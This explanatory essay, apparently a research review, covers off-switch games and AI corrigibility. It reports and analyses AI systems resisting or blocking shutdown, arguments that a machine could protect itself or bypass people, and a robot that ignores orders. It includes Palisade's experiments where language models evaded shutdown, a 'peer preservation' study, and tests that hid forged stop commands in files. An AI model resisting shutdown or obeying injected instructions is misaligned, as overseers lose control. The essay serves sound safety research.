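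A small change to the example, which is not in the paper, also makes the machine harder to stop. If we reverse the sign of every payoff, the machine's best plan is to act at once where it used to switch itself off, and vice versa. It still asks the human in the same situations, but she gives the opposite answers.

| Payoffs | Human's message | Asks | Acts at once | Switches itself off | Expected payoff |
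|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One bit | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Original | None | 20% | 0% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Reversed | One bit | 40% | 40% | 20% | 18.0 |
| Reversed | None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 17.7 |

In the reversed game, losing one bit doubles how often the machine acts unilaterally. The action is worth 30 in 12 of the 20 situations and loses at most 10 in the others, so a machine that can't tell them apart does best by acting. In the original game, the action usually does serious harm, so the same ignorance leads the machine to stop.

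### Giving the machine more to say

Letting the machine report more can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues prove this with a game in which the machine has three possible observations and the human, who can't send messages, has four. In the version below, the machine sees red 25% of the time, blue 25%, and grey 50%, while the human again sees a number from 1 to 4. One payoff, the 3 in the grey column, differs from theirs, for a reason explained later.

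| Payoff from the action | Red | Blue | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| 2 | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| 3 | −40 | −40 | +3 |
| 4 | +40 | +40 | +20 |

If the machine can't send messages, it does best to ask every time. The human doesn't know the colour, so she allows the action only on 4. This rule works well for grey because most of the value there comes from 4. Asking after grey is worth 20/4 = 5, while acting at once is worth (−2 − 2 + 3 + 20)/4 = 4.75.

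With two messages, the machine can use one for red and the other for blue. The human now allows the action on 1 and 4 after "red", and on 2 and 4 after "blue". This raises the value of asking from 10 to 15 for both colours. But no message is left for grey, so if the machine asks after grey, it has to send "red" or "blue", and the human will also allow the action on a number where it loses 2. Asking is then worth only (−2 + 20)/4 = 4.5, so the machine acts without asking.

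A third message solves the problem. After "grey", the human allows the action on 3 and 4, so asking is worth (3 + 20)/4 = 5.75 and the machine again asks every time.

| Machine's messages | Best payoff if it always asks | Best payoff if it acts at once after grey | How often it asks in the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.5 | 7.375 | 100% |
| Two | 9.75 | 9.875 | 50% |
| Three | 10.375 | 9.875 | 100% |

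This time the machine that defers less does act unilaterally. The user is better off with two messages than with one, and the average incentive to defer is also higher, at 7.375 rather than 5.125. The increase comes from red and blue, where the user's answers are now more useful.

Adding a second message can reduce deferring by much more than from 100% to 50%. Red and blue can each have any probability p below one half, provided their payoffs grow in proportion as they become rarer and the grey payoffs are adjusted in the same way. With two messages, the machine defers only after red and blue, so it defers with probability 2p. If p is 1%, deferring falls from 100% to 2%.

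As printed, the example from Garber and colleagues doesn't quite prove this. They set the grey payoff on 3 at 1/(1 − 2p), which is 2 with the probabilities used here. Acting at once after grey then yields 4.5, the same as asking with a message meant for red or blue. A machine that always asks, and sends "blue" for both blue and grey, therefore also gets the best payoff, 39/4 = 9.75, but their list of possible plans leaves this one out.

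The claim is true once the payoff is corrected. Any payoff between 1/(1 − 2p) and 2/(1 − 2p) breaks the tie without changing what the machine does when it has only one message. The table uses 1.5/(1 − 2p), which is 3. With two messages, acting at once after grey then gives 39.5/4, more than the 39/4 from always asking. With one message, always asking is still better, giving 30/4 rather than 29.5/4.

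### A user who ignores the messages

Garber and colleagues write that all their surprising results also hold for a user who ignores the machine's behaviour. They prove this for changes in what the players observe, but it can't be true for changes in the machine's messages, because a user who ignores the messages gives the same answers however many the machine can send. In the game with colours, this user would allow the action only on 4, and the machine would ask every time.

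The game with letters also depends on what the user infers from being asked. When she can't send the machine a message, she agrees on 1 and 3 only because she infers from the question that the letter is X. A user who didn't infer this would expect a loss on every number and always refuse. The machine would then lose nothing by asking every time. If she could still tell it whether her number was low or high, it would have a reason to bypass her when the letter was A and she said "low", or when the letter was C and she said "high", because she would refuse an action worth 1. With this user, removing the message removes the machine's only reason to act unilaterally.

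### Limiting what a machine may hear or report

A designer might stop users from telling a machine about their circumstances, hoping it will ask more often. This could work in the File Deletion Game, where an assistant that knows the user's version never needs to ask. In the game with letters, the same restriction halves how often the machine asks, and if the payoffs are reversed, it also doubles how often the machine acts alone. The designer would have to know which kind of game the machine is in.

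Letting the machine report everything it has seen is safer, because it can then always defer without lowering the payoff. But people can absorb only a limited amount of information. A machine with 20 sensors that are each on or off has more than a million possible readings, and a short summary has to describe many of them the same way. The guarantee still holds if the summary keeps every difference that matters to the user's answer, as "many" and "not many" do in the bug-fixing game. Otherwise, deferring may lower the payoff, as it does for the machine that has no word for grey.

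The designer could also require the machine to ask every time, as Nayebi's scoring does by putting deference first. In the game with colours and two messages, this lowers the user's payoff by only 0.125. In the game with letters, if the machine can't report its letter, she learns nothing from its question, because it always asks. She therefore refuses on every number, and the payoff falls to 0. If the machine has a message for each of the five letters, she can answer correctly every time, and the payoff is 1.3.

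Nayebi also scores truthfulness separately. A truthful report helps the user only if it is detailed enough. In the game with letters, no two letters are good on exactly the same numbers, so a machine that always asks needs all five messages to get the full 1.3. With three messages (one for X, one for "A or B" and one for "C or D"), it can get 1.2.

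## Philosophical objections to deference that rests on ignorance

Most of the machines discussed so far learn only what the game gives them, maximise their expected payoff, hold correct beliefs and know that they have an off switch. Philosophers and AI researchers have questioned each of these assumptions. If one of them fails, a machine that starts out ignorant may still bypass the human, or it may stop without consulting her.

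### A machine that expects to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out an important limit of their model. The machine can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If the machine had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

The other source would have to be better than the human. If she always answers correctly, waiting already gets the full value of every good action and avoids every bad one, so learning can't improve on it. But suppose Rob believes that a hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, who answers wrongly 2% of the time. Asking her is worth 17.48, and booking at once is worth 10. If Rob could instead learn the hotel's exact worth to her from her old travel diaries and then decide alone, it would expect 18 minus whatever it loses by reading them. It therefore bypasses her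 if that loss is less than 0.52. Rob makes this choice before learning anything new, based only on what it expects to learn.

In *Updated deference*, an article on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argues that uncertainty about its goal gives a machine only a temporary reason to defer to people. Suppose designers give a machine a rule for working out its goal from evidence about people, instead of a fixed goal. While the machine is unsure of the goal, it has some reason to let people switch it off, because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. But it would do better to find out what they know and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. If it can predict this, it has a reason to protect itself now.

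The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an example. A machine assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so blue paperclips were probably wrong. Suppose the right product scores 1 and any other scores 0. Choosing at random between the other two, or making half of each, then scores 0.5 on average. The machine will prefer being switched off to guessing if it expects people to score more than 0.5 by pursuing what they want themselves. But it could score nearly 1 by staying on, finding out which product is right and making that.

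Greater ignorance makes shutdown look better only in comparison with guessing. If a million products are equally likely to be the right one, a guess has an expected value of one millionth, so shutdown is better than guessing even if people would then achieve almost nothing. But staying on to find out which product is right is still worth nearly 1, as long as the machine expects to succeed.

Yudkowsky considers several ways to make the ignorance permanent. Designers could try to convince the machine that watching people will never reveal its goal. But the machine was willing to be switched off only because it believed that people's actions served that goal, and if they do, they also reveal it. If people's actions served every remaining possible goal equally well, they would reveal nothing, but the machine could probably find something that served all of those goals better. If the possible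 goals were making paperclips and making staples, for example, it could fill half the universe with each. If no observation could ever settle the question, the machine would pursue the average of the possible goals, as if its designers had given it a fixed goal.

People who reach for the shutdown switch believe that the machine will get its goal wrong even after it has considered all the evidence. Yudkowsky would like the machine to believe this too, but a machine normally expects its conclusions to improve with evidence. He compares the problem to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses. Theories of rational choice treat this puzzle differently, and Yudkowsky suggests that one of them might show how a machine could coherently distrust all its conclusions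 except the decision to shut down.

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers who proposed the off-switch game, replied to the argument in comments that Astral Codex Ten published. He says staying on to observe is an action, so the machine can propose it and wait for an answer. There is no problem if observing is certain to be harmless, but if it uses scarce resources or blocks the train tracks, the machine can't be sure people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask. Russell also objects that the machine in the example is certain that people want either paperclips or staples, which requires designers to have given every other goal a probability of zero. If they had missed the true goal only narrowly and people got 99.9% of what was possible, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine.

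Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. He expects any rule we now know how to write to leave the machine with a goal far from human values when it stops.

Russell's first reply depends on his second. Theorem 1 gives a machine a reason to wait only if the human's answer is right by the machine's own standard. If the machine's goal is to make paperclips in people's favourite colour, people make a mistake by that standard when they stop it and fill the universe with other things. Asking their permission would then greatly set back its goal. But if the designers have left the true goal among the possibilities, and the machine still expects people to judge it best, Russell's reply holds. A designer who withholds information to make a machine defer therefore has to consider what the machine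 expects to learn later and from whom.

### A machine that would rather not learn

Neth questions whether a machine would want the human's information in the first place. The usual reason to expect that it would is Good's theorem. Suppose an agent has several options, f is the payoff from any one of them, and E is what it might learn before choosing. The theorem is:

Σ P(E) × max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

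The left side is the expected payoff from learning first, and the right side is the expected payoff from choosing now. Choosing the best option after each observation can't do worse on average, because the agent could always ignore what it learned and make the choice it would have made anyway. For the hotel that may be worth anything from −10 to 90, learning whether it is worth less than 5 raises Rob's expected payoff from 40 to 40.375.

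The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected payoff, that it is certain to update its probabilities correctly, and that learning changes neither its options nor their payoffs. Neth doubts that machines will always meet these conditions.

Many people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, and Neth suggests that we might want machines to do the same. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of such preferences called risk-weighted expected utility. In this theory, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus the sum of each possible improvement in utility multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function is the square, an improvement with a 90% chance is multiplied by 0.81 instead of 0.9.

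The robot with the box of old paper shows how this can lead an agent to refuse free information. Suppose taking the box out is worth 4 if the owner has finished with it and −6 if she hasn't, and the two are equally likely. The robot has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates that she has finished, taking the box out has a risk-weighted value of −6 + 0.8² × 10 = 0.4, so the robot would do it. Before looking, it faces a 40% chance of gaining 4, a 50% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of losing 6. This gamble has a risk-weighted value of −6 + 0.9² × 6 + 0.4² × 4 = −0.5. The robot therefore prefers to switch itself off without looking, even though looking is free and the gamble's ordinary expected payoff is 1.

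Neth's second example is a machine with imprecise probabilities, which considers a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose an action gains 10 if a fair coin has landed heads and loses 8 if it has landed tails, for an expected payoff of 1. A light may also indicate how the coin landed, but the machine has no idea whether the light is always right, always wrong or somewhere in between. Once the machine looks at the light, its probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1. If it judges each option by the lowest expected payoff in its range, it now values acting at −8 and switches itself off. If it had not looked, it could have kept the expected payoff of 1.

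Even a machine that maximises expected payoff may be uncertain whether it will update correctly. Neth notes that both exact and approximate updating are NP-hard. Any physical machine can also malfunction. He argues that if a machine assigns any nonzero probability to updating incorrectly, its best choice in some situation will be to refuse free information.

However, none of these objections gives a machine a reason to bypass a human who always answers correctly. Waiting is then at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever the action is worth. Buchak's theory and the rule about lowest expected payoffs never rank an option above one that is at least as good in every case and better in some. If the robot's owner always answers correctly, waiting has a risk-weighted value of 0.5² × 4 = 1, compared with −3.5 for taking the box out and 0 for switching off. A machine that doubts its own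 updating can also wait, because the human makes the decision and the machine only has to obey.

Neth doesn't say that dominance limits his objection in this way. He comes closest in a footnote, where he distinguishes a machine that has to carry out Alice's answer from one that hears it and then chooses for itself, and notes that the distinction makes no difference in the original game. His objection therefore needs a richer game, where Alice's answers might be misleading, or where the machine might be free to ignore them and unsure that it would interpret them correctly.

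If the robot's owner answers correctly only 80% of the time, asking her is the same gamble as using the sensor. A robot that maximises expected payoff asks her, because the expected payoff is 1 for asking and −1 for taking the box out, but the risk-weighting robot switches itself off.

A machine that judges each option only by its worst possible outcome is more extreme. The following calculation extends Neth's example, with the hotel worth between −10 and 90.

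| | Book at once | Ask Alice | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome if Alice never errs | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst outcome if Alice may err | −10 | −10 | 0 |

If Alice never errs, asking ties with switching off, and dominance favours asking. But if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that she will approve a bad booking, the machine switches itself off and gives up a booking worth 40 on average. The machine is very cautious, but it does not defer to Alice, because it never finds out what she wanted.

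Giving this machine more information would not make it ask either. If it had information that the hotel was worth at least 20, it would book without asking, because the worst outcome of booking would be 20, while the worst outcome of asking would be 0, since Alice might refuse by mistake. Without that information, it would shut itself down without asking.

Other kinds of caution can lead a machine to act. Suppose the machine with the coin bet can ask a human but has no idea how reliable her answers are. If they were always wrong, she would approve every losing bet and refuse every winning one, so asking would have an expected payoff of −4, compared with 1 for acting at once. A machine that picks the option with the highest worst-case expected payoff therefore places the bet without asking.

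### A missing fact and a false belief

Withholding a fact from a machine may leave it with a false belief rather than uncertainty. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors of this kind are a serious weakness of machines that learn human values. Such a machine follows an instruction to shut down as long as the instruction gives it information about which actions are valuable. Carey presents scenarios in which errors in the reward function, the formula the machine uses to score outcomes, remove this incentive to obey.

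The reward functions in these scenarios have parameters, which are numbers that the machine learns. If programmers make a mistake in a function's formula, it may give the wrong answer whatever numbers the machine learns.

The hotel example can illustrate this, with numbers that are not Carey's. Suppose programmers give Rob a formula with parameters for how much Alice cares about comfort, location and price, and every setting of the parameters puts the hotel's worth between 20 and 90. The programmers forgot about allergies, and Alice is allergic to the hotel's feather bedding, so a stay would actually be worth −30 to her. If Rob thinks she answers wrongly 2% of the time, it expects 55 from booking and 53.9 from asking, so it books without asking. Even if she objected first, Rob would conclude that she had made a mistake, because the hotel is worth booking under every setting of its formula.

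Now suppose the formula includes allergies, but Rob doesn't know whether Alice has one. If it thinks there is a 10% chance, booking is worth 46.5 and asking is worth 48.45, so it asks. Neither version of Rob knows whether Alice has an allergy, but the second asks because it knows that she might. It would ask at any probability above about 3.6%.

Thorstad offers a possible reply, although he is discussing a different theorem. He doubts that an agent would continue towards a catastrophe after people had emphatically asked it to stop, unless it was badly confused about human preferences or hardly cared about them. Rob's case partly supports him. Suppose Rob assigns a 1% probability to Alice having an allergy, which is too low for it to ask. If she objects anyway, the probability rises to 33%, and Rob still expects about 27 from booking. If she objects again, and her mistakes are independent,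 the probability rises to 96% and Rob drops the plan. Repeated objections can therefore correct a machine that assigns even a small probability to the reasons behind them. But no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero, so Alice could never persuade the version of Rob whose programmers forgot about allergies.

People need the off switch most when the programmers have made a mistake, but that mistake can also give the machine a reason to ignore the switch. Carey recommends looking for machines that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, programmers might only need to verify one small module, rather than get all of the machine's initial beliefs and its reward function right. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of doing this.

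### A machine that plans as if nobody will switch it off

Another approach leaves the off switch out of the machine's reasoning. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this "ignorance" and describes agents that behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen. One example is an agent that uses Q-learning, a common method for learning by trial and error how valuable each action is. The agent estimates these values as if it will always act optimally in future, so it does not account for the possibility that somebody will change its software.

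*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a general way to design such agents. The agent builds a model of a world that differs by design from the real one, works out which action would be best there, and then takes that action in the real world. Holtman uses this method to construct an emergency stop button and a terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function without giving it an incentive to manipulate them.

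In a simple version for an off switch, pressing the button does nothing in the model world. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 to a machine, blocking the button reduces that value by 1, and the real chance that somebody will press the button before the job is done is 50%. If the machine plans with the real odds, the expected value is 5 for leaving the button alone and 9 for blocking it, so it blocks the button. If it plans in the model world, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and blocking it is still worth 9, so it has no reason to resist.

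The machine also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's wire breaks and repairing it would lower the machine's payoff by 1, its expected payoff is 9 if it repairs the wire and 10 if it leaves the wire broken. If a shortcut that cuts the wire would raise its payoff by 1, it takes the shortcut. Soares and colleagues found the same weakness in their scoring rule.

*Human Control* describes an improved version called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Such an agent doesn't try to influence which instruction it receives, but it prepares for all of them, so it has a reason to keep the wire intact and to avoid building machines that nobody can stop. But the agent must consider the possibility of a shutdown to prepare for it, so causal indifference gives up some of the agent's ignorance.

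A machine that plans in a model world may know where its shutdown button is and what the button does, but it doesn't use this knowledge when it chooses an action. Designers who instead hid the button would have to hope that the machine never found it, which brings back the problem of a machine that learns later. Either way, people can stop the machine while the button works, but the machine doesn't defer in the sense of the off-switch game, because it never proposes an action and waits for their answer.

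### Whether a machine needs to be uncertain at all

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that uncertainty is necessary if people are less than fully rational, as does *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. A machine that is certain of what a person wants treats any disagreement with her as her mistake.

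Benavoli and colleagues add that the way companies train language models can make people look less rational than they are. Companies often ask people which of two answers they prefer and don't let them say that they can't compare the two. A person forced to choose may choose differently on another day, and the machine will treat this as an error. The researchers therefore want machines to allow for incomplete preferences, meaning that a person may neither prefer one option to another nor regard them as equally good.

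The argument for uncertainty applies to a machine that defers only because the human's answer helps it choose, and even then uncertainty may not be enough to make it defer. Nayebi considers an agent that can rewrite its own reward, permanently fixing it at more than twice the most it could otherwise get in one step. Shutdown gives the agent a reward of 0 forever. The rewritten reward is the same whatever the world is like, so uncertainty about the world doesn't make rewriting less attractive.

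For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues rely on giving obedience priority, not on the machine's uncertainty. What a person wants depends on what she has just said, because if she says "shut down", she wants the machine to shut down. Thorstad makes a similar point about his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting until he tells it to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. If a machine adds points for obedience to points for its work, any task worth more points than obedience will outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make obedience infinitely more important, so that no amount of work can compensate for evading shutdown. The machine then obeys regardless of how much it knows about the task.

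The philosopher Elliott Thornley changes the machine's preferences in another way. Thorstad describes Thornley's theorem that an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome of being off. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It may prefer finishing two tasks in an hour to finishing one in an hour, but it has no preference between an hour of work and a day of work. Learning how much it could achieve by staying on longer therefore gives this agent no reason to stay on.

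Thorstad objects that such agents perform poorly when more time would be useful. He describes a game in which an agent collects coins and can make the game last five steps instead of two by pressing a button. Researchers who build on Thornley's idea train agents to choose each length equally often. Suppose such an agent could collect 1 coin in the short game and 99 in the long one. It would collect 50 on average, while an agent that always extended the game would collect 99. It would still receive the maximum score on the researchers' measure of usefulness, which compares the coins collected in a game only with the most that could be collected in a game of the same length.

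Thorstad compares this agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off with the money. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The dominance argument for waiting in the off-switch game doesn't have this flaw, because the machine's move doesn't affect what the action is worth.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores giving a machine the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as a secondary goal. Conitzer would put the machine inside two sandboxes, which are barriers that limit what software can reach. The inner sandbox is weak enough for any machine with dangerous abilities to break out of it, and an off switch sits just outside. For example, the designers could set up a public website and tell the machine that a single visit will shut it down. If the machine ever gained unrestricted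 access to the web, it would visit the site and shut itself down.

In this design, taking information away could make the machine more dangerous. If it didn't know about the website, it might use its new access to the web for something else. Conitzer argues that relying on human decisions also has weaknesses, since people may not recognise when a machine has become dangerous, or may not want to lose its benefits. But he has doubts about his own proposal, because the machine might do damage before it shuts down, its owners might strengthen the inner sandbox each time it escaped, and people could come to depend on a machine that one day escapes. The machine also decides for itself when to stop, so it is shutting itself down rather than deferring to people.

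*The Oversight Game* keeps the choice between acting and asking but lets the machine learn from experience when to ask, instead of relying on fixed uncertainty about human preferences. The human decides at the same moment whether to trust the machine or oversee it. The paper proves that a change towards acting alone that benefits the machine can't harm the human if two conditions hold. The first is that asking is a burden for the machine. The second is that whenever either player gains by changing their own behaviour, a single shared measure rises by the same amount. The designer has to set penalties that meet these conditions, so a mistake in the penalties could undermine the guarantee even if the machine's beliefs were correct.

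## Experiments with simulated robots and language models

The machines in the off-switch games start with their beliefs already formed. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that has to form its beliefs from a person's orders. The robot obeyed less as it learned more, which fits the common intuition that ignorance makes a machine more obedient. But it also obeyed less when it couldn't see some of the things the person cared about.

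### A robot that learns from orders

In each round of the simulation, the robot can take one of ten actions, each described by ten numerical features. If the actions were hotel bookings, the features might include price, distance from the station and type of bedding. The person gives each feature a fixed weight, and an action is worth the weighted sum of its features. Only the person knows the weights.

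The person first orders one of the actions. She is noisily rational with β = 2, so she tends to order good actions but often misses the best one. The robot can then take any action, whether or not she ordered it. It finds the weights that would make all her orders so far most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate) and takes the action that is best under those weights.

Milli and colleagues measured the robot's obedience and its autonomy advantage. Obedience is the probability that the robot takes the action the person ordered. The autonomy advantage is the expected payoff of the robot's own choice minus the payoff of following the order. A positive value means that the person gains from a robot that sometimes disobeys, so this measure runs in the opposite direction to the incentive to defer.

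The robot always obeys the first order. With ten actions and ten features, every action is best under some set of weights, so a single order never looks like a mistake. As more orders come in, the robot's estimate of the weights improves, it obeys less often and the autonomy advantage rises. Eventually it learns the weights and obeys only when the person orders the best action.

By a rough calculation from the paper's settings, the person orders the best action a little under half the time, so the robot's obedience eventually falls from 100% to a little under 50%. By the same calculation, the best action is worth about 4.7 on average and the action she orders is worth a little over 3. A robot that has learned her weights therefore gains her about 1.5 per round by ignoring her mistaken orders.

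Milli and colleagues also proved that a robot with correct beliefs, acting on its average estimate of the weights, never does worse than one that always obeys. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. This result is close to the theorem about the off-switch game, except that here the robot hears the person's order before it chooses and isn't bound by it. The less rational the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

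### Features the robot cannot see

A robot that has heard few orders lacks evidence about the weights, but a robot can also lack one of the features altogether, so that no weights it considers could represent what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues found that such a robot obeys less than it would with the right set of features. Its autonomy advantage can fall below zero, which means the person would be better off if the robot always obeyed her.

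As an extreme example, suppose Alice tells Rob to book a mid-priced hotel because it is the only one without feather bedding, but Rob can see only prices. Someone who likes cheap hotels would order the cheapest, and someone who likes luxury would order the most expensive. No weight on price makes a mid-priced hotel the best choice, so Rob treats the order as a mistake and books either the cheapest or the most expensive hotel.

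With ten actions and only one visible feature, the robot can obey the first order only if the ordered action has the highest or lowest value of that feature. In the simulation's settings, this would happen roughly a fifth of the time. Even after learning the feature's weight, the robot would earn about 1.2 per round, compared with over 3 if it followed every order.

Adding features that the person doesn't care about has the opposite effect. The robot has more ways to explain a surprising order, so it obeys for longer. It still reaches the full autonomy advantage eventually, because with enough orders it learns that the extra features have zero weight. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

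In another version of the simulation, the robot can detect signs that it is missing features. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had heard. A robot with the right features should find that it would have obeyed almost every time. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, it concludes that its features are wrong and goes on obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't, although it observes no more of the world.

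Milli and colleagues proved that misjudging how often people err, represented by β, does not change the actions of a robot that uses maximum likelihood. A wrong β multiplies all the robot's estimated weights by the same factor, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. It can change the actions of the robot that would be optimal with correct beliefs, because that robot combines the orders with its initial beliefs, and β determines how much the orders count.

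Carey's shutdown scenarios use the same framework, but he drew a more worrying conclusion from errors in the robot's model. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a debate over whether these machines' treatment of a shutdown order as evidence about what people want is desirable or a flaw. The simulations don't settle this because none of the ten actions is a shutdown. A person who gives a bad order in the simulations loses a little and can give another in the next round, but a robot that wrongly dismisses a shutdown command may not get a second one.

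*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) follows up the idea of a robot that detects gaps in its own model. A simulated robot arm learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee. The features include the arm's distance from a laptop and from a person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup is. When the first demonstrations leave one or two of these features unclear, the arm identifies the likely gaps and asks for demonstrations that target them. This improved what it learned about the person's preferences. The experiments measure the payoff, not obedience, but they show a robot asking for information because it has detected a gap in its model.

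### Telling language models that shutdown is coming

Language models are harder to study in this way because nobody specifies their payoffs or beliefs. Researchers can change only what they tell a model, then count how often it complies with shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test of this kind. They first reported it in 2025 and published a later version in 2026. Thorstad calls it the most comprehensive assessment of its type so far. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and partway through they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

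When the researchers told the models in advance to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues found that models resisted shutdown more often when the command to allow it was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. This may be surprising, because the system prompt is a standing text from the developer that ranks above the user's messages.

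The interpretability team at Google DeepMind investigated the same kind of test in 2025, mainly with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its measure was stricter, because it counted a model as complying only if the model asked for the next problem straight away. A model that did anything else first failed the test, even if it shut down a moment later. The team ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
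|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying has priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has finished the problems | 100% |

The team also ran the last three versions 500 times each with o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and both models complied every time. A model that never resists in 500 runs probably has a true resistance rate below about 0.6% in that exact set-up.

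The fourth row is the closest these experiments come to testing whether a model resists more when it learns that it won't run again. Gemini didn't, at least when the researchers had made their priorities clear. They didn't test the news of its replacement with the vaguer instructions, where that news would have had more room to affect the result.

The DeepMind team concluded that the models had resisted because their instructions conflicted. The user had asked them to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. Gemini's written reasoning supports this reading, but it also contains doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. These doubts appeared in 33% of the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of those where it had a warning and failed to comply.

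The models given less information about the user's priorities resisted shutdown more, and giving them more information made them comply. These results go against the simple intuition that uncertainty about the user's wishes makes an agent more willing to be shut down, but they are consistent with the theorem about the off-switch game. The theorem assumes that the machine treats the human's decision as evidence of what she wants. A model that treats a shutdown message as part of a puzzle doesn't meet this assumption, so uncertainty about the user's wishes gives it no reason to stop.

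Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about reading much into the test by Schlatter and colleagues. First, continuing with the maths problems would have harmed nobody. Second, it is a single study of a single task. Third, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. This was true only after the researchers had told the models to allow shutdown; before that, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Fourth, clearer instructions removed the resistance in the DeepMind tests. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the DeepMind team did not test Grok 4. The team's clearest instructions also changed both the priority of shutdown and the explanation of how to comply, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

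Telling a model more can also make it resist. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models act to keep other models running. They did this more often when they knew that the scenario included other models. This is partly unavoidable, since a model can hardly protect another it doesn't know about. Withholding the information would prevent this form of resistance, but only as long as the model didn't find out by itself.

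### A request that the model cannot verify

Of the language-model experiments, the one by Biyani and colleagues comes closest to removing an observation. In the main runs, the model could check a digital signature to see whether a request to stop came from a trusted operator. The researchers had also run the same six requests without a signature or any way to check.

A model with no way to check may be unable to tell a genuine request from a forged one, much as the poorer bug counter could not tell some bugs from many. If the two look exactly alike, the model has to treat them alike, by stopping for both or for neither. Biyani and colleagues tested both sides of this. They hid 32 forged requests in files and search results that the models read during their tasks, where stopping would be the mistake. The table gives the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2:

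| Model | Disobeyed genuine requests, with a check | Disobeyed genuine requests, no check | Disobeyed the overseer's request, no check | Stopped for a forged overseer's request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
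| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |

The first two columns of figures cover all six requests, with 3,000 planned responses per model when it could check and 300 when it couldn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model that disobeyed less without the check on these tasks, but on the other set, SWE-bench Verified, its disobedience rate rose from 3.6% to 16.0% without it.

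Biyani and colleagues conclude that models without a check ignore fewer genuine requests only if they obey more forged ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely disobeys a genuine request, but it also stops for most forged ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B ignores every forged request and nearly half of the genuine ones. But all the forged requests used the same wording, in which a human overseer orders an emergency halt. The third column of figures gives the results for genuine requests with that wording. On this narrower comparison, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Fable 5 do fairly well, stopping for at least 96% of the genuine requests and at most 5 of the 32 forged ones. Even without a signature, where the text appeared probably helped them tell the two apart. The column is based on only 50 responses per model, so small differences in it mean little.

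The two sets of runs also differed in ways other than the check. In the main runs, the instructions named a trusted operator, and every request came with a line describing it as a signed directive that the model could verify. A model might obey because of that line without using the check. The researchers also tested ten points in each task with the check and only one without it. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of losing a single observation, whereas the bug-fixing game does.

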